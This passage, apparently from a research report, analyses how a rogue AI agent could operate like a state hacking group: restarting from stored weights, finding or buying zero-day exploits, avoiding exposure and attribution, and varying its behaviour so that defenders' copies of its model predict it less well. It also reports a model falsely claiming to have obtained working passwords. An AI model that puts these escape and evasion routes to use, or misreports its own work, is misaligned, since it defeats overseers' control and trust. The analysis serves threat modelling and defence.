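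Relays cannot replace this compute. A hacked television can pass on an agent's traffic, but NetNut's two million devices together could not run one of the strongest models at a useful speed over slow home connections. An agent may be able to replace its relays as easily as Volt Typhoon did and still depend on a small number of machines that can run it. Those machines also cost much more than ordinary servers. The 20-server installation from the forum debate about compute would cost several million dollars to buy, so a host that tolerates abuse would risk losing far more in a raid if it accepted such a tenant.

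An agent that has been shut down can return if somebody has a stored copy of its weights and starts the model again. The copy can sit on a disk for years without using any compute. Even a very large set of weights, at 10 terabytes, would take less than three hours to transfer at one gigabyte per second. The restored agent would lack anything it had learned since the copy was made, unless it had saved notes elsewhere.

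But a stored copy cannot start itself. Another copy still running could start it, as could a person who wants the agent back or a simple program left behind, though such a program would share WannaCry's weakness.

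## What do unknown software flaws cost, and would an AI agent have to buy them?

Attackers also buy exploits, and the best ones cost far more than servers. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed, so it works even against a victim who installs every update. Advertised prices for exploits against modern phones run to millions of dollars, which few buyers other than governments can pay. An AI agent that could find flaws itself would not have to buy exploits.

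### Finders, brokers and buyers

Some people who find flaws report them to the software's maker, often for a reward called a bug bounty. Others sell them to brokers, who resell them to intelligence agencies and other customers that want to use them. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compares the two kinds of payment. TrendAI runs the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws so makers can fix them and awards prizes at hacking contests. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, buys flaws that will stay secret. Its offers date from 2024 and were still on its website in April 2026.

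| Target | Crowdfense's offer | Prizes at TrendAI's contests, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by the owner | $5 million to $7 million | Up to $250,000 |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $1.5 million | $85,000 to $200,000 |
| Firefox on a desktop computer | $300,000 | $85,000 to $200,000 |
| Windows, for an intruder who already has limited access | $100,000 | $30,000 to $90,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet firewall | $100,000 | Not in the contests |
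| Home router | $50,000 | $3,000 to $25,000 |

Brokers pay more than hacking contests do, and much of the difference is payment for secrecy, because manufacturers fix any flaw that wins a contest. TrendAI calculates that brokers pay 20 to 40 times the contest prize for a phone exploit, but only two to five times the prize for a home router exploit. Firewall exploits also look cheap, given that attackers have used a single one against hundreds of victims.

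Brokers' price lists are advertising, and nobody outside the trade knows how close they are to what brokers actually pay. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million, while Crowdfense listed prices up to $3 million and Zerodium, an older broker, up to $2.5 million. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, thought his competitors were probably paying more than they listed.

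Buyers of exploits take a considerable risk. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) explains that customers generally cannot inspect an exploit before they pay for it, and that the longer a sale takes, the more likely the exploit is to lose its value. Buyers therefore often pay in instalments that stop if the software's maker fixes the flaw. This gives the seller a reason to keep quiet about the flaw and not to sell it to too many people.

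Criminals have their own market for exploits. Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, describes how the Russian security company BI.ZONE studied underground adverts for exploits from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32 per cent of the offers and the website software WordPress for 15 per cent, mostly through add-ons written by other companies. Some sales closed in less than six hours. BI.ZONE gave no independent confirmation that the exploits worked as advertised, so a buyer on these forums may be paying for nothing.

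### The L3Harris case

Peter Williams, an Australian, was a senior manager at Trenchant, the cyber division of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026) reports that he stole exploit tools from his employer between 2022 and 2025, and sold eight components to a Russian broker. The company was supposed to sell the tools only to the US government and selected allies.

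Williams's written contracts provided for an initial payment and then periodic payments for follow-on support, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors put the total at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, or at most $500,000 per component. Williams admitted that his employer lost $35 million, almost nine times as much, presumably because its customers had been paying for tools nobody else had. In February 2026 a judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

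On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury sanctioned Zelenyuk and Operation Zero. MeriTalk quotes the Treasury as saying Operation Zero had acquired at least eight tools made exclusively for the US government and its allies. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes this was the first use of a US law against trade secret theft. The sanctions may make it harder for Operation Zero to pay foreign researchers, but they will do little to deter its Russian customers, who include the Russian government.

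### Flaws that governments don't have to buy

Governments can also get flaws without buying them. Intelligence agencies employ their own researchers, and a state can oblige companies to report what they find. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it, so the ministry can know of a flaw while the product's users are still exposed to it. Researchers may not pass unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. The rules are meant to get flaws repaired, but a Chinese intelligence service would have an obvious interest in seeing the reports before that happens.

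Chinese buyers used to advertise openly. In 2020, a project called Nvwa promoted its list of targets on social media, and its website showed that it paid much less for flaws in firewalls and routers than for those in phones and computers. TrendAI found that later regulatory changes had hidden most such programmes from outsiders.

Exploits supplied by a government do not appear in a hacking group's budget. A group that works for a ministry may receive an exploit that would have cost a private buyer $1 million. A rogue AI agent would not have a government to supply it with exploits.

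### How long a flaw stays secret

The best evidence on the lifetime of zero-days comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by the RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart (2017). They studied more than 200 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from an organisation they call BUSBY to keep its real name secret. The public still did not know about more than half of the flaws when the data collection ended.

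On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after BUSBY found it. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. To estimate the average, Ablon and Bogart assumed that the risk of discovery was the same at every age. The share of flaws still secret after t years is then

S(t) = e^(−t / 6.9)

This gives 87 per cent after one year and 48 per cent after five.

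They also found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of a stock of flaws within a year. The formula implies 13 per cent, but that figure comes from a curve the researchers fitted to 127 exploits, whereas the 5.7 per cent is the median of yearly rates that varied widely. Half of known hacking campaigns last 137 days or less, and both figures suggest that most flaws remain usable for much longer than that.

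Once BUSBY's developers had found a flaw, they needed a median of 22 days to write a working exploit, and they finished 71 per cent of exploits within a month. Other development teams said that finding a flaw took about a month on average. From these figures, Ablon and Bogart estimated that finding a flaw and writing the exploit takes about 37 working days. A developer on $150,000 a year costs an employer about $805 per working day, including overheads, so the labour for one exploit costs roughly $30,000.

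That excludes equipment and failed searches. Even so, most exploits on the government market were then selling for $50,000 to $100,000. The researchers attributed most of the price to scarcity and the exploit's value to the buyer. They thought any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

The study is less informative about rivals who keep their discoveries secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the study measured how often flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy worry more about foreign agencies that find the same flaw and tell nobody. The data also end in 2016, long before AI models could search for flaws.

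### Getting in without a zero-day

Most state-backed intrusions don't begin with a zero-day. Hagen found five campaigns that did, 24 that began with deception, eight with a flaw that was already public, 13 with other attacks on websites or networks, and six through a supplier.

These figures probably understate the use of zero-days. Hagen counted only the first successful step, so a group that tricked an employee and then used a zero-day to get further would appear under deception. Victims may also be less likely to notice an intrusion through an unknown flaw.

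Published flaws remain useful to attackers because many organisations are slow to install fixes. In February 2025 the software company Ivanti released a fix for a flaw in a product that gives staff remote access to their employer's network. About a month later, according to TrendAI, a state-sponsored group that analysts call UNC5221 began breaking into devices without the fix. The group did not need to know about the flaw before Ivanti did.

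Expensive exploits also become available second-hand. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) describes Coruna, a hacking kit with 23 iPhone exploits that three separate groups used over ten months. Some of the flaws had been zero-days in earlier campaigns, but Apple had fixed all of them by the time Google saw Coruna in use. The kit therefore worked only on phones with older software, which many people still own.

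Some flaws will never be fixed, such as those in the old routers that Volt Typhoon took over, and an attacker with a stolen password doesn't need a flaw. An AI agent that wanted any foothold would therefore have many free options. It would need a zero-day mainly to enter a particular, well-maintained network, or to avoid sending a deceptive message that somebody might report.

### What AI models found in 2026

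In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published tests of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had many copies of the model search widely used programs for flaws, with each copy concentrating on a different file. The model found almost all of the flaws without human help after the first instruction. Anthropic counted thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

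One search covered OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The worst was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines over the internet. The run that found it cost less than $50, but the total is the fairer price because nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which handles video for many online services, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws, including one that human reviewers and automated tests had missed for 16 years.

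Mythos Preview was also much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Mozilla had already fixed those flaws, and the test left out protections that surround the engine in the full browser. In another case, however, Mythos Preview combined four flaws to break through both layers of protection in a browser. Crowdfense offers $300,000 to $1.5 million for that kind of result.

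Some of the flaws were of limited use to an attacker. Mythos Preview found one in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit. The researchers thought the 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg would also be hard to exploit. The one in OpenBSD lets an attacker crash a machine but not take control of it.

Published flaws were even easier to exploit. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the model could produce exploits for newly disclosed flaws in hours instead of weeks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* describes one exploit that took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The model started from the flaw's public reference number and the record of a change to the code.

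Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners at first, but weaker models that anyone can use have also improved. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tested seven generally available models on a critical flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome. The best early model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding the flaw. In July a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint, which sells AI tools for finding flaws, already knew that the code contained one, while an attacker would also have to pay for searches that find nothing.

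Otto (2026), a journalist with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a critical software flaw in six hours, as described in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*. The flaw was in a WordPress add-on used by more than 40,000 sites, and Otto reported it. Criminals are using models too. In May 2026 Google described the first known case of attackers developing a zero-day exploit with AI, according to Rowe (2026), in *Google Reports a First*.

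### Buying an exploit or searching for one

These figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose an agent wants an exploit that gives an intruder full control of a Linux machine, for which Crowdfense offers $100,000. The broker's customers would pay more, since the broker needs a profit. If the agent searches for itself, its expected cost is

C = S + E / p

S is the cost of a search that finds enough flaws to work on, and E is the cost of each attempt to turn one of them into an exploit. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, so the agent needs 1/p attempts on average.

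This example uses $20,000 for S, the upper limit for the OpenBSD search, and $2,000 for E, the upper limit for the exploit that Mythos Preview built from a published flaw. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the exploit costs 20,000 + 2,000 / 0.1 = $40,000, well below the broker's price. If one in 50 succeeds, it costs $120,000, and buying would be cheaper. When p is one in 40, the exploit costs $100,000, the same as the broker's price.

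The evidence on p is mixed. When Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, it caused roughly 600 crashes and took full control in ten cases, or about one for every 60 crashes. But those were single runs, and an attacker would keep working on a promising crash. The success rate in the Firefox experiment was far above one in 40.

Prices are also falling fast. The cost of finding Xint's flaw fell by about 90 per cent between July and September. If S and E both fell that much, the $40,000 exploit would cost $4,000, which is within the budget of a lone professional hacker on RAND's scale of attackers.

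A rogue agent with its own copy of the weights would use compute to find flaws instead of buying them. If a rented chip costs $2.50 an hour, $40,000 buys 16,000 chip-hours, or about four days on the 160 chips in the forum debate. The agent could do little else in that time, but it would not need a broker, a contract or anyone's trust.

At $40,000, the agent costs more than the $30,000 RAND estimated for labour, although RAND left out failed searches. More importantly, the work no longer requires a rare specialist. About 20 people produced BUSBY's exploits over 14 years, and three of them wrote more than 40 per cent of those with a recorded author.

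### Repair, and the shrinking life of a secret

Defenders can run the same searches. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives software companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview so they can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar models. Professional reviewers checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of them.

Repairing the flaws took much longer than finding them. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws. People had to check reports of serious flaws before sending them out, and the developers then had to write and test each repair. Users must also install the repair, and some never do.

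Keeping a flaw secret while it is being repaired has become harder. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, before the repair was public. Open-source projects often discuss a flaw within a small group until the repair is ready, and a rumour from that group may now be enough for an attacker to find the flaw.

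The searches also threaten the stocks of flaws that governments and brokers keep secret. d'Antoine calls a zero-day in heavily searched software a "half-day", because somebody else's model may soon find it too. If AI sped up the discovery of flaws tenfold, the average lifetime in RAND's formula would fall from 6.9 years to about eight months. An intelligence agency that had saved exploits for years would lose most of them, while an attacker that could keep finding new flaws would lose much less.

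Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the end, because they can search new code for flaws before releasing it. They think attackers could have the advantage in the meantime. Much depends on whether organisations such as hospitals and water companies, which often run old software for years, install repairs.

### Does the price still keep attackers out?

An AI agent no longer has to buy unknown flaws for most software. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Google's threat analysts reached the same conclusion. An attacker with a few thousand dollars and a good model can now look for flaws that once required a specialist team or a broker. Published flaws were already cheap to exploit.

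The barrier is still substantial for the hardest targets. Attacking a fully updated iPhone without any action by its owner requires several flaws that work together reliably, and none of these tests measured what such an attack would cost. States also still have an advantage in testing because they can buy the exact equipment a target uses and rehearse on it. This matters because an exploit that works in a laboratory may fail on a busy network.

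Finding unknown flaws now depends partly on access to a strong model. A rogue AI agent would already have a model, so its ability to find flaws would depend on which weights it had and how many chips it could run them on. An agent based on a model as capable as Mythos Preview would seldom need to buy a zero-day. A much weaker one might have to rely on published flaws and stolen passwords, as many state-backed groups already do.

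## How do mistakes, leaks and defections expose groups, and would AI agents suffer them?

A hacking group with good exploits can still be exposed by its own members. Some of the most revealing disclosures began with an officer who kept a receipt or a leaker with a grudge. An AI agent would avoid some of these failures, but it has others that people don't.

### The Hague, April 2018

The four GRU officers who flew to The Hague were trying to get into the network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018) reprints the Dutch account. The officers parked a hired car at the hotel next door. The boot held equipment for hacking wireless networks, and the antenna lay under a jacket on the rear shelf. The equipment was running when Dutch military intelligence stopped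 the officers on 13 April.

Dutch and British intelligence had been following the men, who were careless. According to The Journal, the evidence they left included a taxi receipt for a ride from GRU headquarters to a Moscow airport. Two of them held passports with consecutive numbers, which appear in the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/796 concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks* (2025).

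The worst mistake was to bring equipment that still held data from earlier trips. The U.S. Department of Justice says this data confirmed that the GRU had used the equipment at a hotel in Lausanne in 2016, on the dates when somebody hacked a Canadian anti-doping official's laptop there. The data also showed a connection at a hotel in Kuala Lumpur in December 2017. The failed operation exposed earlier ones that had gone undisturbed, and it stopped the officers from travelling on to a Swiss laboratory that was analysing chemical weapons.

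The Dutch escorted the four out of the country and published their names that October, to make it harder for them to work abroad. Their unit, also known as APT28, kept operating. The UK government's *Profile* (2025) holds it responsible for hacking cameras near ports and border crossings between 2022 and 2024 to track foreign aid to Ukraine. Exposure evidently did not ruin the career of one of the four, Evgenii Serebriakov, who, according to the Council, has led Sandworm, another GRU hacking group, since spring 2022.

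APT28 also found a way to attack a target's wireless network without sending anyone. SecurityWeek reports that Volexity, the security company that investigated the attack, pointed out that this removed the risk of arrest. The group may have learned from what happened in The Hague, but it may also have chosen remote access because it is cheaper and safer.

### The Dutch watch on APT29

de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections* describes an infiltration that began in the summer of 2014. Hackers from the AIVD, the Dutch general intelligence service, got into the network that APT29 used in a university building near Red Square. About ten people usually worked there. The AIVD also gained access to a security camera in the corridor, compared pictures of everyone who entered with pictures of known Russian spies, and concluded that the SVR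 led the group.

That November, APT29 broke into the US State Department's unclassified network. The Dutch told the Americans which command-and-control servers the group was using. For 24 hours, the Americans cut off one connection after another while the group kept trying to get back in. Switching servers quickly does little to help a group if the defenders are watching it switch.

The warnings had limits. Before the Americans drove the group out, it used its access to send a deceptive email to a White House employee, then used the employee's password to enter the White House network. In 2015 the AIVD watched the group attack the Democratic Party, but the United States took months to understand the warning.

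The access lasted between 1 and 2.5 years. The newspaper notes that even a new firewall can end such access. Its account relies on six anonymous sources. The AIVD declined to comment, and AP reports that the Dutch interior minister would not address the account either.

This infiltration was more useful than a published report because APT29 did not know that anyone was watching, so it had no special reason to change its tools. When American officials later told reporters about help from a "western ally", the Dutch services were furious and became more cautious about sharing intelligence. APT29 kept operating and later broke into SolarWinds.

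### Conti and Black Basta

The extortion gang Conti declared its support for Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and somebody published the gang's internal messages in retaliation. DomainTools describes the leaker as a purported Ukrainian researcher, or possibly a member of the gang. Dark Reading's *Post-Breakup, Conti Ransomware Members Remain Dangerous* reports that the messages appeared to confirm a suspected link between Conti's developers and the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

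In May, Conti began closing its servers, chat rooms and negotiation site. IBM's *Despite Conti shutdown, operators remain active and collaborative in new factions* names five groups that emerged from the gang, including Royal and Black Basta. One security company concluded that Conti's leaders had planned their new ventures months before the closure, so the leak may have sped up a change already under way.

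Black Basta began operating in April, a month before Conti closed. Its payment pages and negotiating style resembled Conti's, but Intel 471's *Using cybercrime as cover* could not confirm that it was Conti under a new name. Its link to Conti is about as uncertain as the one between APT10 and MirrorFace.

Some former members were punished. In September 2026, an American court sentenced Oleksii Lytvynenko to four years in prison for his part in the Conti conspiracy, more than four years after the gang closed (US Department of Justice, *Ukrainian National Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Wire Fraud Conspiracy*, 2026).

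In February 2025, somebody calling themselves ExploitWhispers leaked about 200,000 of Black Basta's messages and said the gang had attacked Russian banks, which would have broken the usual bargain between Russian criminals and their government. The messages helped researchers identify the gang's leader. Black Basta soon faded, but members had already been quarrelling and leaving for other gangs, so the leak was probably only part of the cause.

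### Files stolen from a Kimsuky operator

Other hackers can expose a state-backed group by breaking into its members' computers. In August 2025 the hacker magazine *Phrack* published an article by two people calling themselves Saber and cyb0rg, who had broken into the computer of someone they believed to be a member of Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group. They released tools, passwords, records of attacks on South Korea's military counterintelligence service, and source code from the South Korean foreign ministry's email system.

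The two intruders thought the operator was North Korean, partly because he kept regular office hours in Pyongyang time. Other analysts saw signs that he was Chinese, or worked for China as well, so even access to the computer a hacker works on may not show who employs him. The files gave South Korea a chance to find and close break-ins, but Kimsuky continued its attacks.

### What would an AI agent give away?

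An AI agent doesn't take taxis and has no face for a camera to record. It would not leak colleagues' messages over a war or an unpaid salary, and police can't offer it money to inform. It doesn't need sleep or holidays, so analysts could not guess its time zone from its working hours, though nonstop activity might itself suggest an AI agent. People the agent hired could still betray it.

AI agents do, however, make careless mistakes. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 contests in which one AI agent attacked a practice network and another defended it. In one contest, the defender ran a script to secure some computers, but the script left a readable password in a temporary folder, where the attacker found it. Another defender locked itself out. Both mistakes were made by defenders, but an attacking agent could leave a password behind in the same way.

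The attacking agents were noisy. Some made more than 50,000 attempts to guess passwords, and others kept scanning the network long after they had run out of useful things to try. None disguised its traffic or erased its traces, although some of the human groups they were imitating are known for doing so. The defender never noticed the attacker in four of the contests, and took between eight minutes and about two hours to notice it in the rest.

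An AI agent may also misjudge its own work. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, the AI model sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. If an agent wrongly reports that it has deleted its tools from a network, other copies may rely on that report and leave the tools for defenders to find.

Infiltration could reveal more about an AI agent than it did about APT29. People keep much of a plan in their heads, but an agent that works for weeks has to save notes because its model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. It may write those notes in ordinary language, and a defender who can read them may learn what the agent has done and what it intends to do next. Encryption would protect the notes in storage, but the agent has to decrypt them to use them.

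Defenders may be able to trick an AI agent into helping them, though they can't bribe it. An agent reads files, web pages and messages on the systems it enters, and may follow instructions that defenders have planted in them. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Balassone and colleagues mention earlier work that used it to subvert AI hacking agents. A successful injection could make an agent reveal its servers or stop working. A human intruder might also believe a false document, but would be unlikely to obey an order written in a stolen file.

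### Can analysts still recognise a group by its habits?

Balassone and colleagues, most of whom work at Alias Robotics, which develops AI for cybersecurity, designed their contests to test whether AI agents could undermine attribution based on attackers' methods. They instructed agents to imitate five groups: APT28, APT29, the Chinese group APT41, Sandworm (also called APT44) and Lazarus. They drew each agent's instructions from the group's entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods.

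Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker every time. Each of the five imitations faced two defenders on each of two networks, for a total of 20 contests. One defender ran the same model as the attacker, and the other ran a much smaller model. One network resembled a technology company's and had about 20 machines. The other represented a healthcare provider and a government agency, and had about 15 machines and stronger internal barriers. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare before the attack, and each contest lasted about six hours in total.

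The researchers measured how many machines the attacking agent took over, how soon the defender noticed, and how closely the agent's methods matched the group's entry in the catalogue. They measured the match with two ratios, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's methods that appear in the group's entry. Recall is the share of the entry's methods that the agent used, excluding those that the practice network could not support, such as attacks on phones.

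The result depended on the network's design. All ten attackers broke into the company network and took over between two and 12 machines. On the better-divided network, nine of the ten took over none, and the other reached two machines after the defender's session ended. The precision figures below come from the company network, where the attackers got far enough to use a wide range of methods.

| Group imitated | Methods observed | In the group's entry | Precision |
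|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| Sandworm (APT44) | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

The researchers conclude from these figures that an agent could plausibly pass for the group it imitates, so anyone with a suitable model could stage an attack and get another country blamed. But they also write that the agents' traces bore little resemblance to the assigned groups, because recall was only 4 to 34 per cent across the 20 contests. Although most of an agent's actions were in the group's entry, they covered only a small part of what the group is known for.

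High precision is weaker evidence of a good disguise than it looks, because many groups scan networks and steal passwords. An agent that matches APT28's entry at 71 per cent might match APT29's nearly as well. The researchers also took the agents' instructions and the marking scheme from the same catalogue. None of their measures had an analyst guess which group was behind an attack.

The agents also left out much of what analysts use to identify a group. They wrote no custom malware and sent hardly any deceptive emails. ESET linked MirrorFace to APT10 partly through the ANEL backdoor, and an agent could not fake such evidence without the program. The AIVD could see who came to work, so it did not depend on catalogued methods. The experiment therefore casts doubt on attribution by general habits, but much less on attribution by rare tools or spying.

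The more important finding for rogue AI is that the agents behaved alike. Whichever group they were imitating, they all began with the same kinds of scanning and password guessing. In eight of the ten contests on the company network, the attacker took over a program the defenders used to manage their computers and used it to give its own orders. None of the five instructions had suggested this.

Defenders can learn little from such a habit about which government is behind an attack, but it may help them identify the model. With a rogue agent, identifying the model is more useful, because defenders then know which developer to ask for help. The habit's reliability is uncertain because every attacker used the same model and the same surrounding software. An early check with different software reproduced the precision results for two of the five groups, but the researchers have not yet tried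 other attacking models.

### Defenders with a copy of the agent

Defenders who have the weights of the model an agent uses can test deceptions on their copy. They can also run it many times in a replica of a real network and record what it does.

Suppose a copy makes a particular move in eight of every ten rehearsals, as the attackers on the company network did with the management program. Defenders can put an alarm there. If each copy of the agent makes that move with probability q, and n copies choose independently, the chance that at least one sets off the alarm is

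P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

When q is 0.8, two copies give a 96 per cent chance of an alarm. If the agent varies its methods so much that q falls to 0.1, ten copies still give a 65 per cent chance. Spreading to more networks therefore makes it more likely that at least one copy will be caught, even if the agent is usually careful.

How much that matters depends on what information the captured copy holds. The equipment from the car in The Hague held traces of trips to two other countries, and an agent's machine might similarly hold the addresses of other copies. If defenders can read its memory or disk before it shuts down, they may get both the weights and the notes. They could then restart the copy from the same saved state as often as they like, trying a different deception each time. The copy would have no memory of earlier attempts, whereas a human prisoner learns from each interrogation and can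 decide to say nothing.

An agent could limit the damage by keeping its copies separate, as APT29 did with its servers, but the copies would then share less with each other. It could also try to be less predictable. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even with identical instructions. Copies that work on different networks for weeks will collect different notes and may come to behave differently. The agent could also retrain some copies, which would change their weights and make the defenders' version a poorer guide to how they behave. But retraining would take compute and might make those copies less capable.

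All five imitations opened their attacks in much the same way, which suggests that new instructions alone may not be enough to make an agent harder to predict. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had asked the agents to imitate particular groups, not to be unpredictable. Rehearsals could also mislead defenders, who may not have the agent's notes or surrounding software. Their copy of the agent may recognise the replica as a test and act differently.

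The agent can use the same technique against its opponents. If a company guards its network with a widely available model, an attacking agent can rehearse against a copy of that model and look for its habitual mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 played both sides in ten of the 20 contests, but neither side could practise against the other beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show which would gain more from practising.

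## Which countermeasures need a person or a government at the other end?

Defenders can deceive an intruder or clean an infected machine without the intruder's consent. Governments often also try to make attackers give up, by charging hackers with crimes, freezing their money and bargaining with the countries that employ them. These measures depend on a person who fears the consequences or a government that can order the attackers to stop, and a rogue AI agent may have neither behind it.

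The simplest theory of deterrence treats the attacker as somebody who weighs costs against benefits. The attacker holds back if

p × c > b

Here p is the chance of punishment, c is how much the punishment would hurt the attacker, and b is the benefit of the attack. Real hackers don't calculate this precisely, and a soldier may have to follow orders whatever the result. But the formula helps show why a measure fails. The punishment may be too unlikely or too mild, or the attacker may be something the punishment cannot hurt.

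### Charges and arrests

Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, examined 24 criminal cases that the US Department of Justice had made public since 2014. The cases involved 93 people whom prosecutors or the researchers linked to the governments of China, Iran, Russia, Syria or North Korea. Police had arrested 6 per cent of the 93. If a hacker's chance of arrest is 6 per cent, the threat of prison deters only when the hacker would lose about 17 times as much from prison as they gain from hacking. The true chance is lower, because prosecutors never charge most hackers.

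Ordinary cybercriminals also run little risk of arrest. Third Way's *To Catch a Hacker* estimates that less than 1 per cent of reported computer crimes in the United States lead to an arrest, while police solved about 18 per cent of property crimes and 46 per cent of violent crimes in 2016. But one hacker can commit hundreds of crimes, so each hacker is more likely to be arrested than the rate per crime suggests.

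The people arrested were mostly outsiders who had helped a state. Su Bin, who worked for a small aerospace firm, gave Chinese military hackers inside information that led them to valuable files on American aircraft. Canadian police arrested him in 2014. Karim Baratov, also arrested in Canada, was a criminal who had helped Russian intelligence officers hack Yahoo. Nima Golestaneh, an Iranian arrested in Turkey, pleaded guilty in the United States, and President Obama then conditionally pardoned him during the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme.

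Such people still risk arrest when they travel abroad. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese man, at an airport in Milan at the request of the United States. American prosecutors accuse him of stealing COVID-19 research for China's Ministry of State Security while he worked for a private company. An officer who stays in his own country runs almost no risk of arrest unless its government turns against him.

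Prosecutors have to choose between publicizing charges, which warns the suspect to stay at home, and keeping them secret so that police can wait for the suspect to travel. Secret charges might have changed the outcome in The Hague in April 2018. Hinck and Maurer think that because American prosecutors had no charges ready, the Dutch did not send the four GRU officers to the United States. The officers also had diplomatic passports, and the Dutch described their own operation as military rather than police work.

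Public charges have uses beyond arrest. Prosecutors must convince a grand jury or a judge that the evidence is strong enough to support the charges, and must be ready to prove the case at trial, so charges are more persuasive than an official's statement. Charges also provide a legal basis for seizing domains and online accounts, and the technical details in them help defenders. The drawbacks are delay and the risk of revealing how investigators got their evidence.

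Some criminal charges seem to have had a direct effect. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese company, with stealing trade secrets. The company disbanded a month later, though its staff may have carried on elsewhere. Students at Columbia suspected the same of APT1's staff. Hinck and Maurer conclude that charges do not harm governments enough to make them stop hacking. They compare bringing charges to policing organised crime, which reduces criminals' gains without ending the crime.

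### Sanctions and rewards

Sanctions on individuals have little effect on an officer who keeps his savings in Moscow and does no business abroad. Evgenii Serebriakov, one of the four men from The Hague, still leads Sandworm despite American charges and European sanctions.

Sanctions can also work through other people. In November 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned two Iranians in connection with an extortion campaign and, for the first time, published the addresses of their Bitcoin wallets. Americans then knew which payments to refuse. Publishing addresses can work even if the wallet's owner is not afraid, so it could hinder an AI agent that pays for its own servers. The agent could open new wallets quickly, but it would have to move its money into them without anyone linking them to the old ones.

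Friedman (2026) argues in *The US Playbook for Digital Warfare* that prosecutions and sanctions are now core instruments of American power. Friedman accepts that they do not necessarily stop hostile operations, but thinks they gradually build deterrence by making operations more burdensome, exposing the people responsible and restricting their networks. This claim is hard to test because a government can always say that hacking would have been worse without the sanctions.

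Rewards work only if someone who knows a secret is willing to sell it. The US State Department offers up to $10 million for information about people who attack American critical infrastructure for foreign governments. It generally keeps its informants secret, so outsiders can't tell how well the rewards work. A reward might persuade a data-centre employee to report the machines an agent is running on, but it would do little to persuade the agent's own copies.

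### The agreement between Obama and Xi

The best evidence that pressure can change a government's behaviour is the agreement that Presidents Obama and Xi announced in September 2015. China and the United States promised not to use hacking to steal secrets for private companies, but both remained free to spy on each other's governments.

The United States had been increasing pressure for more than a year. It charged the five APT1 officers in May 2014, and Su Bin's arrest followed in June. Hinck and Maurer cite later reporting that Chinese officials took the arrest even more seriously than the charges. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions over hacking. The Cipher Brief reports that China arrested a number of hackers on an American list just before Xi's visit to Washington, and describes the arrests as an obvious response to the threat of sanctions.

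The agreement's effect on theft is disputed. Security companies reported a significant drop in Chinese thefts from American firms. But the decline FireEye measured had begun in mid-2014, so the agreement could not have caused all of it. The charges and the arrest might have contributed.

By late 2017 and early 2018, researchers were reporting more theft of trade secrets again. Some attributed this to economic espionage moving from the military to the Ministry of State Security. If so, part of the earlier decline may have reflected the time it took for the ministry's hackers to replace the military's, although the ministry's APT10 group had been stealing from companies all along.

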